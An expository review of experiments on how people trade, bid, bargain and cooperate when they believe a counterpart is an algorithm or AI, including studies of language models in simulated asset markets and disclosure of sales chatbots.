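A trader who expects algorithms to be rational has less hope of reselling an overpriced share. The experiment by Cheung and colleagues supports this explanation for human traders, and a simple game called the *beauty contest* shows how it works for machines. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The name comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers won by picking the faces that other readers found prettiest.

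Suppose a player in a large group expects the others to average 36. The best choice is two-thirds of that, or 24. If the player expects everyone else to reason this way, and to expect the same of each other, the best choice keeps falling until it reaches 0, the only number at which nobody has a reason to change. Now suppose the player thinks half the group are AI agents that will choose 0, while the humans will still average 36. The expected average is 18, so the best choice is 12. If only a tenth are AI agents, the average is 32.4 and the best choice is about 22. Even slight suspicion therefore lowers the choice somewhat, whereas a player in the stag hunt may ignore suspicion until it passes a threshold.

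People seem to expect language models to reason strategically. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), the same participants played a beauty contest for money against humans and against language models. Participants chose lower numbers against the models, mainly because more of them chose 0. Most of the change came from those who were good at strategic reasoning. Participants who chose 0 explained it by the models' ability to reason and, to the researchers' surprise, their inclination to cooperate.

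This expectation can lead to a worse guess if it is wrong. Suppose the AI agents, which make up half the group in the example, actually choose 30. The average is then 33 and the target is 22. A player who chose 12 because they expected the machines to be rational does worse than one who ignored the machines and chose 24.

Traders' expectation that programs would act rationally could explain Farjam and Kirchkamp's smaller bubbles, but the effect is large given how little reason traders had to suspect programs. Each trader faced five others, with a 50% chance that one of them was a program, so on average a trader could expect a tenth of the possible buyers to be programs. Losing a tenth of the people who might overpay seems too little to cut mispricing by 28%. It might be enough if traders also expected the other humans to become more cautious, since each trader's caution lowers everyone else's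 hope of reselling, but otherwise something else must have contributed.

One possible explanation is that people feel less uncertain about what the other traders will do. Akiyama and colleagues compared markets of six humans with markets in which one human traded with five programs, knowing that they would buy and sell only at the fundamental value. According to Farjam and Kirchkamp, the markets with programs had no bubbles. This is to be expected, because the programs' own trades would hold the price near the fundamental value. But a participant who was confused about what the shares were worth would have been just as confused in either market. Akiyama and colleagues also collected price forecasts and concluded that uncertainty about other people explains part of the mispricing usually seen in these markets.

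Their design removed the uncertainty by telling people exactly what the machines would do. Suspicion usually adds uncertainty, because a trader who merely suspects an algorithm is present does not know its strategy. Jacob Leal and Hanaki found later first orders and more volatile forecasts, as one would expect from people who had become less certain.

Expecting machines may also make trading less exciting. Farjam and Kirchkamp cite research in which computer gamers were more aroused when they knew they were playing with or against people, and an experiment in which exciting videos shown before trading led to larger bubbles. In *Emotions in hybrid financial markets*, Cominelli, Rho and colleagues (2024) measured the emotions of 72 traders with questionnaires, sensors for pulse and skin conductance, and software that reads facial expressions. They told participants whether none, four or seven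 of the eight traders in their market were artificial. Emotions were milder with more artificial traders, as expected, but bubbles were larger.

This does not rule out a calming effect on prices, because the added programs were *noise traders*, which imitate inexperienced people and can themselves push prices away from the fundamental value. Participants' beliefs and the programs' behavior changed together, and only three of the markets were all human. Cominelli and colleagues also found signs that negative emotions help limit bubbles. If so, calmer traders could make a bubble worse, because less fearful traders have less reason to sell.

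Finally, people may trade less, or later, because they fear that an algorithm will exploit them. This would explain why expecting a spoofer slowed price convergence. It explains less about the market maker, which was not designed to mislead anyone, and it does not fit Farjam and Kirchkamp's experiment, where trading was, if anything, faster.

Telling traders that the market includes an algorithm that trades at random would help to separate these explanations. If bubbles still shrank, traders' expectation of a rational algorithm could not be the cause, and a loss of excitement would become a more likely explanation.

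### Whether language models trade rationally

Farjam and Kirchkamp ran their sessions in 2014, when a trading algorithm meant a program that followed human-written rules. A suspected algorithm may now be a language model, and researchers have begun to put language models in the kinds of markets where human traders create bubbles.

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran markets for a share whose fundamental value stayed at 14. In each single-model market, 20 copies of one model traded with each other for 30 periods. The researchers also ran 19 human-only markets. The average human price typically missed the fundamental value by about 21 units, more than the share was worth. Prices in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o markets missed it by less than 1. Henning and colleagues conclude that language models are generally close to textbook rationality and have only a muted tendency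 to form bubbles. But Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, and prices in the GPT-3.5 markets rose steadily without crashing.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran nearly the same market for 20 periods with 14 models and found clearer bubbles. The average price across all their simulations rose above 14 and then fell back, as prices do when people trade. The models forecast that recent price rises would continue. A 10% price rise in the latest period raised their forecast of the return over the next ten periods by about 6 percentage points, although the fundamental value never changed.

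The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions, because the average result depends heavily on which models are included. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, Llama 3.1 70B typically missed the fundamental value by about 11 units, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B missed it by about 0.2. Even the worst of these models stayed closer to the value than Henning and colleagues' human traders. Ouyang and Sui also shrank the bubbles by telling the models to avoid particular biases, and enlarged them by encouraging those biases. A trader who knows only that a counterpart is a language model, or which company made it, can therefore predict little about how it will trade.

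A more capable model is not always a steadier one either. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where six traders forecast the price and their forecasts determine it:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The price is the average forecast plus 3, divided by 1.05, where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98. The market works like a beauty contest game in which the target is close to the average guess instead of two-thirds of it, so a shared mistake shrinks only slowly.

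Three of the models, GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini Flash, forecast 60 or very close to it when they traded with copies of themselves. Five others produced bubbles, some with prices near the limit of 1,000. The remaining seven avoided bubbles but produced biased forecasts or unsteady prices. Saxena and colleagues think that bubbles come from models of middling ability, which can spot and extend a trend but can't work out the fundamental value. In one of their tests, which fits this explanation well, Qwen3-14B produced bubbles when it could reason before answering and none when the researchers switched its reasoning off.

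The models that found the fundamental value of 60 stopped forecasting it when they were placed among different models. If five traders keep forecasting 100 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is about 92. The sixth trader misses by 32, and in this market a forecast that misses by more than 7 earns nothing. The sixth trader would do better to forecast 98, since the price would then be about 98. When Saxena and colleagues put one copy of Gemini-3-Flash among five copies of Qwen3-14B, it first forecast 60 but soon switched to predicting what the others would predict. It earned an average of 536 points per period, against 388 for the Qwen models, and made the price swings larger. GPT-5 Mini also gave up on 60 and followed the trend, but it earned less and dampened the swings.

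Markets with several different models were unpredictable. Saxena and colleagues ran the same mixture of six models 50 times, and about half the runs produced a bubble, although only two of the six models formed bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves. In some runs the price was fairly stable for 25 periods and then became volatile. Henning and colleagues ran three mixed markets, one of which also produced a noticeable bubble.

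All three studies used models that stronger ones have since replaced, and none put people and language models in the same market. Still, Gemini-3-Flash's behavior undermines the expectation that may have restrained human traders in the earlier experiments. People who expect a rational machine to refuse to overpay assume that being rational means trading at the fundamental value, which is true only if the other traders do so too. In a rising market, a rational machine, like a rational person, may buy because it predicts that it can resell at a higher price.

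## Bidding and bargaining against a counterpart described as a machine

Bidders and negotiators often face only one or two counterparts and may be told something about each beforehand, whereas traders in an anonymous market can only guess how many of the others are algorithms. In recent experiments, people bid less when they read that the counterpart might be a machine trained to play optimally, and they offered less to bargaining partners labeled AI, even though those partners were people.

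### An auction that traps its bidders

In an *all-pay auction*, every bidder pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins the prize. Lobbying is similar, because the losing side doesn't get its money back. Ferraz and Houf had pairs of players compete in real time for 100 points. Each click raised a player's bid to 5 points above the highest bid. Only the player who was behind could give up, and the round ended when that player gave up or did nothing for ten seconds.

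Suppose two players are bidding for a prize worth 100, and both must pay their final bids. One has bid 100 and the other 95. If the trailing player gives up, they lose 95, but if they raise to 105 and win, they lose only 5. So they raise, and the former leader, now behind with a bid of 100, faces the same choice. Each raise makes sense if the other player is about to give up, but together the players can pay far more than the prize is worth.

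Each pair played 30 rounds, and the price of a round was the highest bid when it ended. The typical pair's average price was 50 points, but 14.2% of pairs averaged more than the prize. The stakes were small, since 100 points were worth 20 pence. Players who finished below zero got no bonus but owed nothing, so someone far below zero could keep bidding at little risk. These rules were the same for everyone, so they can't explain differences between conditions, though people might bid more carefully with their own money.

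Before playing, some participants read that their opponent was a human, an AI trained to imitate humans, an AI trained to play optimally, or simply "an AI". Others read that two kinds of opponent were equally likely, or only that they faced "an opponent". Both AI agents had learned from about 104,000 decisions by human players, and the one "trained to play optimally" gave more weight to decisions that had turned out well. Ferraz and Houf know of no optimal strategy for this game, so "optimally" described the aim of the training.

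They cite a 2015 experiment as a precursor to their crossed design. In it, Teubner, Adam and Riordan replayed human bids but labeled them as a computer's. The auction used sealed bids, so prices could not escalate.

### Which descriptions changed the bidding

When people read only "an opponent" and faced a human, the median price was 56.2 points. For the same actual opponent, telling people that it was or might be a human raised the median by 6.7 points of the 100-point prize, while naming the optimizing machine lowered it by 8.8 points. The 95% interval for the difference between these two descriptions is about 6 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

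Describing the counterpart only as "an AI" had no detectable effect, and neither did describing it as "an AI trained to imitate humans". Ferraz and Houf conclude that how the machine is described matters more than the fact that it is a machine. That is plausible, but the experiment could have missed a real effect of the "an AI" label. The estimated effect of that label was a reduction of 3.2 points, and the p-value of 0.28 implies a 95% interval of roughly −9 to +3. This interval includes an effect as large as that of the optimizing label.

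People who read that they faced either a human or an optimizing machine were in a position close to ordinary suspicion. The regression adds the two effects (6.7 − 8.8) and predicts little change in price. But the published estimates pool certain and uncertain descriptions, so they don't show separately how people given the mixed description bid.

The optimizing label mainly reduced *re-raises*, which are bids by a player who is already ahead. If the bids are 100 and 95 and the leader re-raises to 105, the rival must add 15 points instead of 10 to take the lead. The optimizing label cut re-raises by about 0.7 per round, and naming a human added about 0.6. Neither description clearly changed how often people *responded*, which means bidding when behind. This is surprising because responding keeps a player in the trap.

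Ferraz and Houf suggest that people become more competitive when their counterpart might be human, while pushing a machine that plays optimally seems futile to them. They found no sign that the descriptions made people bid faster or slower, but did not measure excitement directly. They had not planned the analysis of re-raises in advance, so it needs repeating.

The label effects don't seem to depend on people firmly believing the label. After the last round, 78% of participants guessed that they had faced an AI, including 67% of those who had faced a human. Ferraz and Houf infer that a human label can raise prices even among people who think they are playing a machine. The inference is a little too strong, because they asked only once, after 30 rounds, and people may have believed the label at first. But if growing doubt weakened the labels, their effects should have faded over the rounds,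 and the estimates show no clear decline.

A bigger worry is that differences caused by the sessions' dates could be mistaken for effects of the wording. The session that promised a human opponent came first, starting on February 10, and every session that mentioned the optimizing machine ran between March 19 and 22. Some sessions with other descriptions also ran in late March, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

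### Three people, 12 points and an AI label

An auction lets people vary how hard they compete, but the game that Godazgar and colleagues used also let players choose a partner or offer someone a smaller share. Three players divided 12 points on a triangular grid, where each cell stood for one division. They could communicate only by moving to a cell to propose its division. When at least two players had stayed on the same cell for ten seconds, the deal was final, and anyone who hadn't joined got nothing. A point was worth about 25 pence at the start of a round and steadily lost value until it was worth nothing after two minutes.

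The same three people played ten rounds together, and their labels never changed. Each player saw the other two players' labels but didn't know their own, so being labeled AI could affect a player only through how the others treated them.

The 18% gap in earnings had two parts. In mixed groups, players labeled AI were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, against 88.2% for players labeled human. When they were included, they earned £0.873 on average, against £0.996. Godazgar and colleagues divided the gap of £0.150 per round as follows:

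exclusion: (0.882 − 0.835) × (0.996 + 0.873) / 2 ≈ £0.044, or 29%

worse terms: (0.996 − 0.873) × (0.882 + 0.835) / 2 ≈ £0.106, or 71%

In earlier experiments with the same kind of game, Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues found that women earned less than men mostly because other players left them out of deals. Here, players included in the deal bore most of the loss, so an institution that checked only whether people represented by AI took part in agreements would miss most of it. But exclusion can also lead to worse terms, since a player who has been left out once may settle for less in the next round.

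When players labeled human faced one opponent of each kind, they first offered 3.33 points to the opponent labeled human and 2.39 to the one labeled AI. Players labeled AI also discriminated, offering 3.23 and 2.58, as one would expect since they did not know how they appeared to others. Even when all three players joined the deal, those labeled AI earned about £0.12 less.

In two-player deals, people kept 5.37 points with an "AI" partner and 5.26 with a human one, a difference that was not statistically reliable. When players labeled human faced one human and one "AI" opponent, they still made 63% of their two-player deals with the human. They seem to have preferred human partners, though they did not clearly earn more or less with them.

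The gap was larger when most of the group appeared to be human:

| Group | Player labeled human | Player labeled AI | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three "humans" | £0.805 | – | £2.42 |
| Two "humans", one "AI" | £0.882 | £0.659 | £2.42 |
| One "human", two "AIs" | £0.873 | £0.756 | £2.39 |
| Three "AIs" | – | £0.768 | £2.30 |

Totals calculated from average earnings per round show that the label mainly moved money from the "AI" player to the other two. A lone "AI" grouped with two "humans" earned about 15 pence less than a player in an all-human group, and the other two together earned about 15 pence more. The bargaining was about as efficient as before, so an institution that tracked only total gains from trade would miss this shift.

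Half the groups read that AI players were independent agents, and half read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was £0.160 per round with the first description and £0.148 with the second. Godazgar and colleagues had expected a smaller penalty for delegates but found little evidence of one. A moderate reduction is still possible, because the interval includes one of about 8 pence, roughly half the gap. The opening offers may reflect such a reduction. Players labeled human offered "AI" opponents 0.93 points less than human ones under the agent description and 0.68 less under the delegate description, but the researchers did not test that difference.

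The experiment used one simple game and an American online sample. Of the 3,249 people who joined a group, 2,234 remained in the analysis, and the published counts don't show whether people labeled as AI dropped out more often. Because the labels were definite, players who wanted to treat an AI worse always knew which opponent to choose. A negotiator who thinks one of two opponents is an AI, but can't tell which, has to offer both less, offer neither less, or guess.

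### When a person receives the machine's earnings

Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, had people play the ultimatum game against humans and algorithms. They described the algorithm as imitating humans or as optimizing its gains, or gave no description, and they varied whether a person benefited from its earnings. Participants generally treated humans and all the algorithms alike, but they were more willing to give up their own money when a person benefited from the algorithm's earnings.

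These descriptions resemble the ones Ferraz and Houf used, but here the optimizing description made no general difference. It may matter less in the ultimatum game because a responder has a definite offer to accept or refuse and doesn't have to predict how the proposer will react. In the auction, each bid depends on whether the bidder expects the other side to keep going.

In a newer experiment with a longer negotiation, *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people in Osaka divide 100 points with either another person or a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If the second player refused the first player's opening offer, they could make a counteroffer. If the first player refused that, they made a final offer. At each new stage, the first player's points kept 60% of their value and the second player's kept 40%.

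Working backward from the last stage shows what two purely selfish players would do. In that stage, the first player could claim nearly all 100 points, which would then be worth 36. The second player would therefore have to offer 60 points in the middle stage, since 60% of 60 is 36. That would leave the second player 40 points, worth 16, so the first player needs to offer only 16 in the opening stage.

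People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4, or 38.3 when the AI's earnings might go to another participant. Responders accepted 85.3% of offers below 50 points from people and 86.0% from the AI, but they accepted 97.6% from the AI when its earnings might go to another participant.

The increase in acceptance is hard to explain by self-interest. In that condition, people received their own earnings only half the time, and otherwise received the earnings of an AI that had bargained with someone else. Refusing an offer therefore cost them less than usual, so people who cared only about their own money had no new reason to accept. Some may have misread the rule and thought they could receive the points they gave the AI, although most seem to have understood it.

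The evidence is still thin. Each condition had only 26 people, and the main test treats their repeated answers as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The comparison of humans with GPT-5.4 also mixes the belief effect with the presence effect, because people both knew they were playing an AI and saw how it played.

Even so, neither this experiment nor the one by Godazgar and colleagues clearly showed that people offered more, or shared more generously, when the machine acted for a person. Having a person behind the machine did matter when people decided whether to refuse an offer, perhaps because a refusal takes away points that are already available. An AI delegate may therefore protect its owner better when it makes offers than when it receives them.

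### Different expectations or less concern

People might offer a machine less because they expect it to accept less or because they care less about what it gets. Expectations alone can lower offers. Suppose that in an ultimatum game over 10 points, people accept an offer of 4 with probability 95% and an offer of 3 with probability 60%. A selfish proposer would offer 4, which earns 6 × 0.95 = 5.7 points on average, rather than 3, which earns 7 × 0.60 = 4.2. If the proposer thinks a machine would also accept 4 with probability 95% but would accept 3 with probability 90%, offering it 3 is better because that earns 7 × 0.90 = 6.3, even though the proposer cares no less about the machine than about the person. With these numbers, a proposer who is unsure whether the other player is a machine will offer 3 only if they think the probability is above about 71%.

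Lower concern for machines does not easily explain the auction results. Each raise threatens to cost the other player money, so people who cared less about a machine's losses should have bid more aggressively against it. Instead, they bid less aggressively against the optimizing machine. The results fit better with the explanations that people expected the machine not to back down and that they enjoy beating a human more. Enjoying a win over a human more is a difference in motive, but hardly a kinder attitude to humans.

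Godazgar and colleagues leave the question open for group bargaining. Two details of their experiment are some evidence against expectations being the whole explanation. The instructions described the AI as trained on human gameplay, so players had little reason to expect unusual behavior. The gap also didn't clearly shrink over ten rounds, although the "AI" players were people and bargained like people. But a wrong expectation can confirm itself if players offer an "AI" player less from the start and that person accepts because the points are losing value. The players then learn that the "AI" accepts less.

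Fu and colleagues asked people beforehand what opening offer they expected. The predictions did not differ significantly between the human and AI conditions, and the main results held after accounting for them. This is some evidence that concern matters, but someone deciding what to offer needs to predict what the other side will accept, and people can expect the same offers from humans and machines while expecting the machine to settle for less. Participants who faced the AI were slightly more likely to say that they had tried to find the lowest offer it would accept.

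Responders' choices show more clearly whether people care who gets the money, because accepting or refusing an offer requires less prediction than making one. Responders accepted more often when a person might benefit, which suggests that they did care. People also reported less anger and disappointment when bargaining with the AI than with a person. Fu and colleagues review other studies, whose results are less consistent. Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people refused disadvantageous offers more often when they came from an AI, whereas Fu and colleagues found no such difference. In *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022), many responders gave up money to bargain with a human instead of an AI, possibly because they disliked the AI or expected worse offers from it.

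Both explanations are probably right, in different settings. Expectations seem to matter more in the auction, where success depends on predicting when the other side will stop. In bargaining, lower concern very likely contributes, but how much is unknown. To measure it, researchers could ask players, before their first offer, to predict the smallest share each opponent would accept, and pay them for correct predictions. If players who predicted the same minimum for a human and an "AI" still offered the "AI" less, expectations could not be the reason.

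### Hard and soft machine bargainers

People who expect every AI to bargain ruthlessly will often be wrong. Of GPT-5.4's 260 opening offers, 253 were exactly 40 points, close to what people offered and far above the 16 that a selfish player would have chosen. When it refused an offer, it usually made a counteroffer that would leave it worse off than accepting. In one condition, its average counteroffer was 58 points, which left it 42 points, worth only about 17 after the delay. By Fu and colleagues' measure, the AI lost points by refusing in 40 of 41 cases.

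Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, report that language models in the ultimatum game fall into several types. Some come close to the selfish benchmark, some imitate human preferences, and some offer the other side more than half. As proposers, the models gave up a large share of the total, and an even larger share when the responder was human.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared bargaining styles in a game where three players traded colored chips that each valued differently. People, language models and purpose-built statistical agents played in separate groups. People proposed trades that looked fair but often failed. GPT-4o, an older model, made more concessions, which other copies of it usually accepted. People and GPT-4o had similar total gains. The statistical agents bargained hard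 and had many proposals refused, but still achieved the highest total. A concessive style is therefore common among language models but not a property of machines in general.

The rules of the negotiation also matter. Fu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which human retailers negotiated prices and quantities with language models acting as suppliers. The results mostly resembled those of negotiations between people. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and could only exchange structured offers, the models obtained higher prices.

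People adjust to the machine they face, though not always to their own advantage. In the Osaka experiment, participants lowered their opening offers over the ten rounds in every condition, probably because they learned how strong the first player's position was. Responders who faced the AI came to accept nearly all of its unequal offers, while those who faced people changed little. An AI that offers 40 every time gives people little reason to think that holding out will bring a better offer.

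The agents in the auction never gave up when they were only one step behind, so a person could win a round only by raising again while ahead. Participants did this much more often against agents than against people, by about 10 bids per round, though part of the increase may have come from the agents' slower pace, which left more time to click. Prices against agents started higher than prices between two people but were lower by the third or fourth round.

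Both sides finished with a profit in 14.9% of human pairs but only 5.1% of pairs with an agent, even though prices were lower with an agent. Two people sometimes settle into a truce in which they take turns winning at low prices. The agents had learned from 206 human pairs, only 28 of which had reached this outcome, so they had few examples to copy. With the actual opponent held fixed, the optimizing label also reduced the chance of both sides profiting by about 5 percentage points. Suspecting a strong machine may therefore keep bidders from overpaying but make them less likely to seek a truce.

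People may also treat a machine's offer as information. Fu and colleagues report that in Shen and Jin's (2024) experiments with imagined purchases, people adjusted their counteroffers less when they bargained with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. A seller could exploit this to make buyers overpay by presenting an arbitrary price, even one chosen by a person, as the output of an algorithm.

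### Telling customers that the caller is a chatbot

Bargainers in a laboratory must deal with the counterpart they are assigned, but customers on a sales call can hang up. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, says in its press release *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* that they were customers of a financial services company. The calls followed a tight script, which suited the chatbots of the time.

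When a sales chatbot did not disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as a proficient worker and four times as much as an inexperienced one. When it identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%, to slightly below the inexperienced worker's level. The same chatbot made both kinds of call, so the difference came from what customers believed. The drop may understate the effect of knowing, because some customers who were not told could have guessed.

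Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, ended the call sooner and bought less. Luo and colleagues attribute the lost sales to a belief that the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it performed as well as a proficient worker when customers didn't know. The optimizing label, by contrast, suggests a competent machine. A machine label can thus discourage people from pushing a counterpart in an auction because it seems too strong, or make them distrust one in a sales call because it seems less capable.

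The loss was smaller when the disclosure came later in the call, and also among customers who had used AI before. Many more people have used AI now than in 2019, which is one reason not to expect an 80% drop today.

Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) found a much smaller effect in a newer field experiment, *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, in which a chatbot dispatcher called 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because answering a dispatcher takes less commitment than buying a financial product. A driver also has less need to trust the caller's judgment, since a load is worth about the same whoever offers it. The size of the effect probably depends heavily on how much the other party relies on the caller's advice.

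### Bargaining when the use of AI is private

In most of these studies, researchers either tell participants definitely what they face or tell them nothing. Real negotiators increasingly use AI in private, and the other side sees only an offer. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this situation. In that study, 243 people played the chip-trading game in groups of three. Each game offered one kind of AI help: an advisor that proposed a move, a coach that commented on the player's own idea, or a delegate that acted for the player. On every turn, each player decided privately whether to use it.

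Players liked the advisor best, with 44% preferring it and 19% the delegate. Only access to the delegate, however, significantly increased a group's total gains. The AI's proposals created more value than people's own in all three versions of the game, but players with the advisor or the coach often changed or ignored its proposals. The delegates also raised gains by 21.6% for people who weren't using one, because they proposed trades that were better for everybody.

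This is a presence effect, since Zhu and colleagues did not vary what people believed about the source of an offer. People accepted good trades from unlabeled machines. If a label had made them as wary as the players in the game by Godazgar and colleagues, some of those trades might have failed or left the person using the delegate with worse terms. Testing this would require an experiment that keeps the same delegates and varies only what the other players read about them, with some players reading that an offer *might* come from an AI.

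## Cooperation and trust when the partner may be an AI

Many dealings between strangers depend on whether each side will give something up for the other's benefit. People often do this less for a machine, a difference that the review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) calls the *machine penalty*. It is less clear whether people also cooperate less when they only suspect that they are dealing with a machine. Dvorak and colleagues found no drop in cooperation when people did not know whether ChatGPT had made their partner's decision, but cooperation did fall in a newer experiment where group members might be consulting AI. A theory from 1982 implies that suspecting a partner of being a certain kind of machine can make people cooperate more.

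### Five games with ChatGPT deciding for a person

In the study by Dvorak and colleagues, 2,905 of the 3,552 participants played the games. Each player faced every situation twice, first with ChatGPT available to decide for them, and then without it, against a partner who had it. In one condition, ChatGPT had a 50% chance of making the partner's decision. In another, the partner chose whether to delegate. In both, the player without ChatGPT gave two answers, one in case the partner decided and one in case ChatGPT did. In the hidden condition, the partner could also delegate, but the player without ChatGPT gave a single answer that applied either way.

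Participants played the ultimatum game, the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and a coordination game. In the coordination game, each player picked one of five names (mercury, venus, earth, mars or saturn). Both got 5 points if their picks matched and 2 if they didn't, so the best choice was the name the other player was most likely to pick.

| Decision | Human decides for the partner | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
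|---|---|---|
| Sent points in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Points returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular name | 69% | 60% |
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Smallest acceptable offer, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

People's pessimism about ChatGPT was only partly justified. It cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so the 30% of players who defected against it in the stag hunt got 5 points instead of 8. But people were right to trust it less, because it returned little as a trustee, and they had good reason to find it hard to predict, because it rarely picked the popular name in the coordination game. The presence effect was still mostly positive, since ChatGPT's generous choices raised average payoffs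 in most of the games, but the belief effect was negative, since people cooperated with it less.

Some players first answered seven questions about their personality, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT then decided for them as a person with those preferences would. Neither this personalization nor previous experience with ChatGPT reduced the penalty. The penalty was about twice as large when the partner had chosen to delegate as when ChatGPT took over at random, which suggests that people also react to the choice to delegate. Dvorak and colleagues found that people were not significantly less generous toward ChatGPT itself when the partner had chosen to delegate, so some of the difference may come from people rewarding partners who decided for themselves.

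Players delegated 38% of their decisions when the partner would know and 41% when the partner would not. The difference is small, but it would be expected if players foresaw the penalty and delegated more when they could avoid it. They also rated hidden delegation as slightly more appropriate than open delegation. Both delegation rates are probably higher than they would be elsewhere, because players who delegated did not have to write a justification for their decision.

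### What disclosure costs

People can't learn from single decisions like these that the machine is a good partner. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues let people learn this by having them play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. Their learning program, S++, rewarded cooperation, tentatively forgave lapses and punished long runs of defection. Averaged across what they had been told about their partner, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with the program and 41% with other people. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points.

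The label made no clear difference in the first round. By the second and third rounds, people who thought they faced a bot cooperated less, whatever the partner had done so far, and the gap lasted through all 50 rounds. A declared bot did worse than a human at first and caught up only because cooperation between two people declined over time while cooperation with the program held steady.

The researchers also tried to remove the penalty without lying. They told 190 people that their partner was a bot and that data showed people do better when they treat it like a human. These people behaved much like those who were told only that it was a bot. One sentence of advice is a weak treatment, but the result suggests that people weren't simply unaware that cooperating would benefit them.

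Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues raise the possibility that people might agree to let machines hide that they are machines. They compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen. People would have to agree to it as a general policy, because a machine that asks a partner for permission to pass as human reveals that it is a machine.

The experiment does not show that a policy of hiding bots would work. Participants who cooperated with the hidden bot had read that it was human and had little reason to doubt it. If people knew about the policy, they would have reason to suspect every partner, and even an explicit "human" label would lose much of its value. The benefit of hiding a bot would then depend on how people treat a partner they are unsure about. The hidden condition in the study by Dvorak and colleagues is better evidence on that question, because its participants knew that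 their partner might have delegated.

### Exploiting a machine that cooperates

People may defect against a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and are willing to take advantage. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) separated these motives by recording beliefs along with choices. Their artificial agent behaved like a human and played on behalf of one. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, people cooperated less with the agent than with other people. They were also more likely to defect against the agent while expecting it to cooperate, even though the person it played for stood to lose.

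*Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, a statement from the University of Munich (LMU), reports that participants in a set of experiments were as willing to take a risk on an AI as on a person, but betrayed the AI's trust much more often to earn more money. The review in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* adds that people report less guilt about exploiting machines.

The results from Dvorak and colleagues only partly fit this. Their participants were clearly less willing to trust ChatGPT with points. But trustees, who move last and so have nothing to predict, returned only slightly less when ChatGPT represented the sender. In this study, lower expectations therefore probably mattered at least as much as lower concern.

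Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found no penalty for AI partners in one-shot games, but Dvorak and colleagues found a penalty of seven percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma. Sample size may explain the conflict. Reliably detecting a seven-point difference between two separate groups would take about 800 people in each, far more than most laboratory experiments have. Dvorak and colleagues had over 1,900 people answer for both kinds of partner.

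A machine can avoid the penalty by acting fairly, but apparently not by being as generous as possible. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment in which 1,152 people played social dilemmas where players could exchange messages beforehand. The language models played as selfish, cooperative or fair characters, and only the fair ones drew as much cooperation from people as human players did. The fair models sometimes broke a promise to cooperate, as the human participants did, but still established cooperation as the norm.

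### Why people might not penalize an unknown partner

A simple rule shows why it is surprising that people in the hidden condition cooperated as much as they would have with a known human. Suppose someone cares about human partners but not at all about machines. Defecting gains this person g and costs the partner h. The person gives a human partner's loss a weight of α compared with their own, and thinks the partner is a machine with probability p. They cooperate if

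α(1 − p)h ≥ g

The left side is the harm the person expects to do to a human, multiplied by how much they care. With g = 2, h = 5 and α = 0.6, the condition becomes 3(1 − p) ≥ 2, so the person cooperates if p, the chance that the partner is a machine, is at most one third, and defects otherwise.

Those values of g and h occur in the prisoner's dilemma that Dvorak and colleagues used, when the partner defects. By defecting too, a player gains 2 points and the partner loses 5. If the partner cooperates, defecting gains the player 3 and the partner loses 4. The same person would then defect even against a known human, because 0.6 × 4 is 2.4, which is less than the gain of 3. Real people tend to do the reverse and cooperate with cooperators. The rule leaves out reciprocity, so it can't predict cooperation rates, but it shows how concern for humans should change with suspicion if nothing else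 changes.

If α varies across people, the rule predicts a partial drop in cooperation. With g = 2 and h = 5, anyone whose α is at least 0.4 cooperates with a known human. A 41% chance that the partner is a machine raises this threshold to 0.4 / 0.59, or about 0.68, so people whose α falls between the two values should switch to defecting.

Dvorak and colleagues' payoff score showed no sign of a drop when people did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. The 95% interval for the difference from a known human partner, calculated from the published test, runs from about −0.005 to +0.04. The experiment was therefore large enough to detect a drop much smaller than the 0.04 to 0.08 seen when people knew that ChatGPT had decided.

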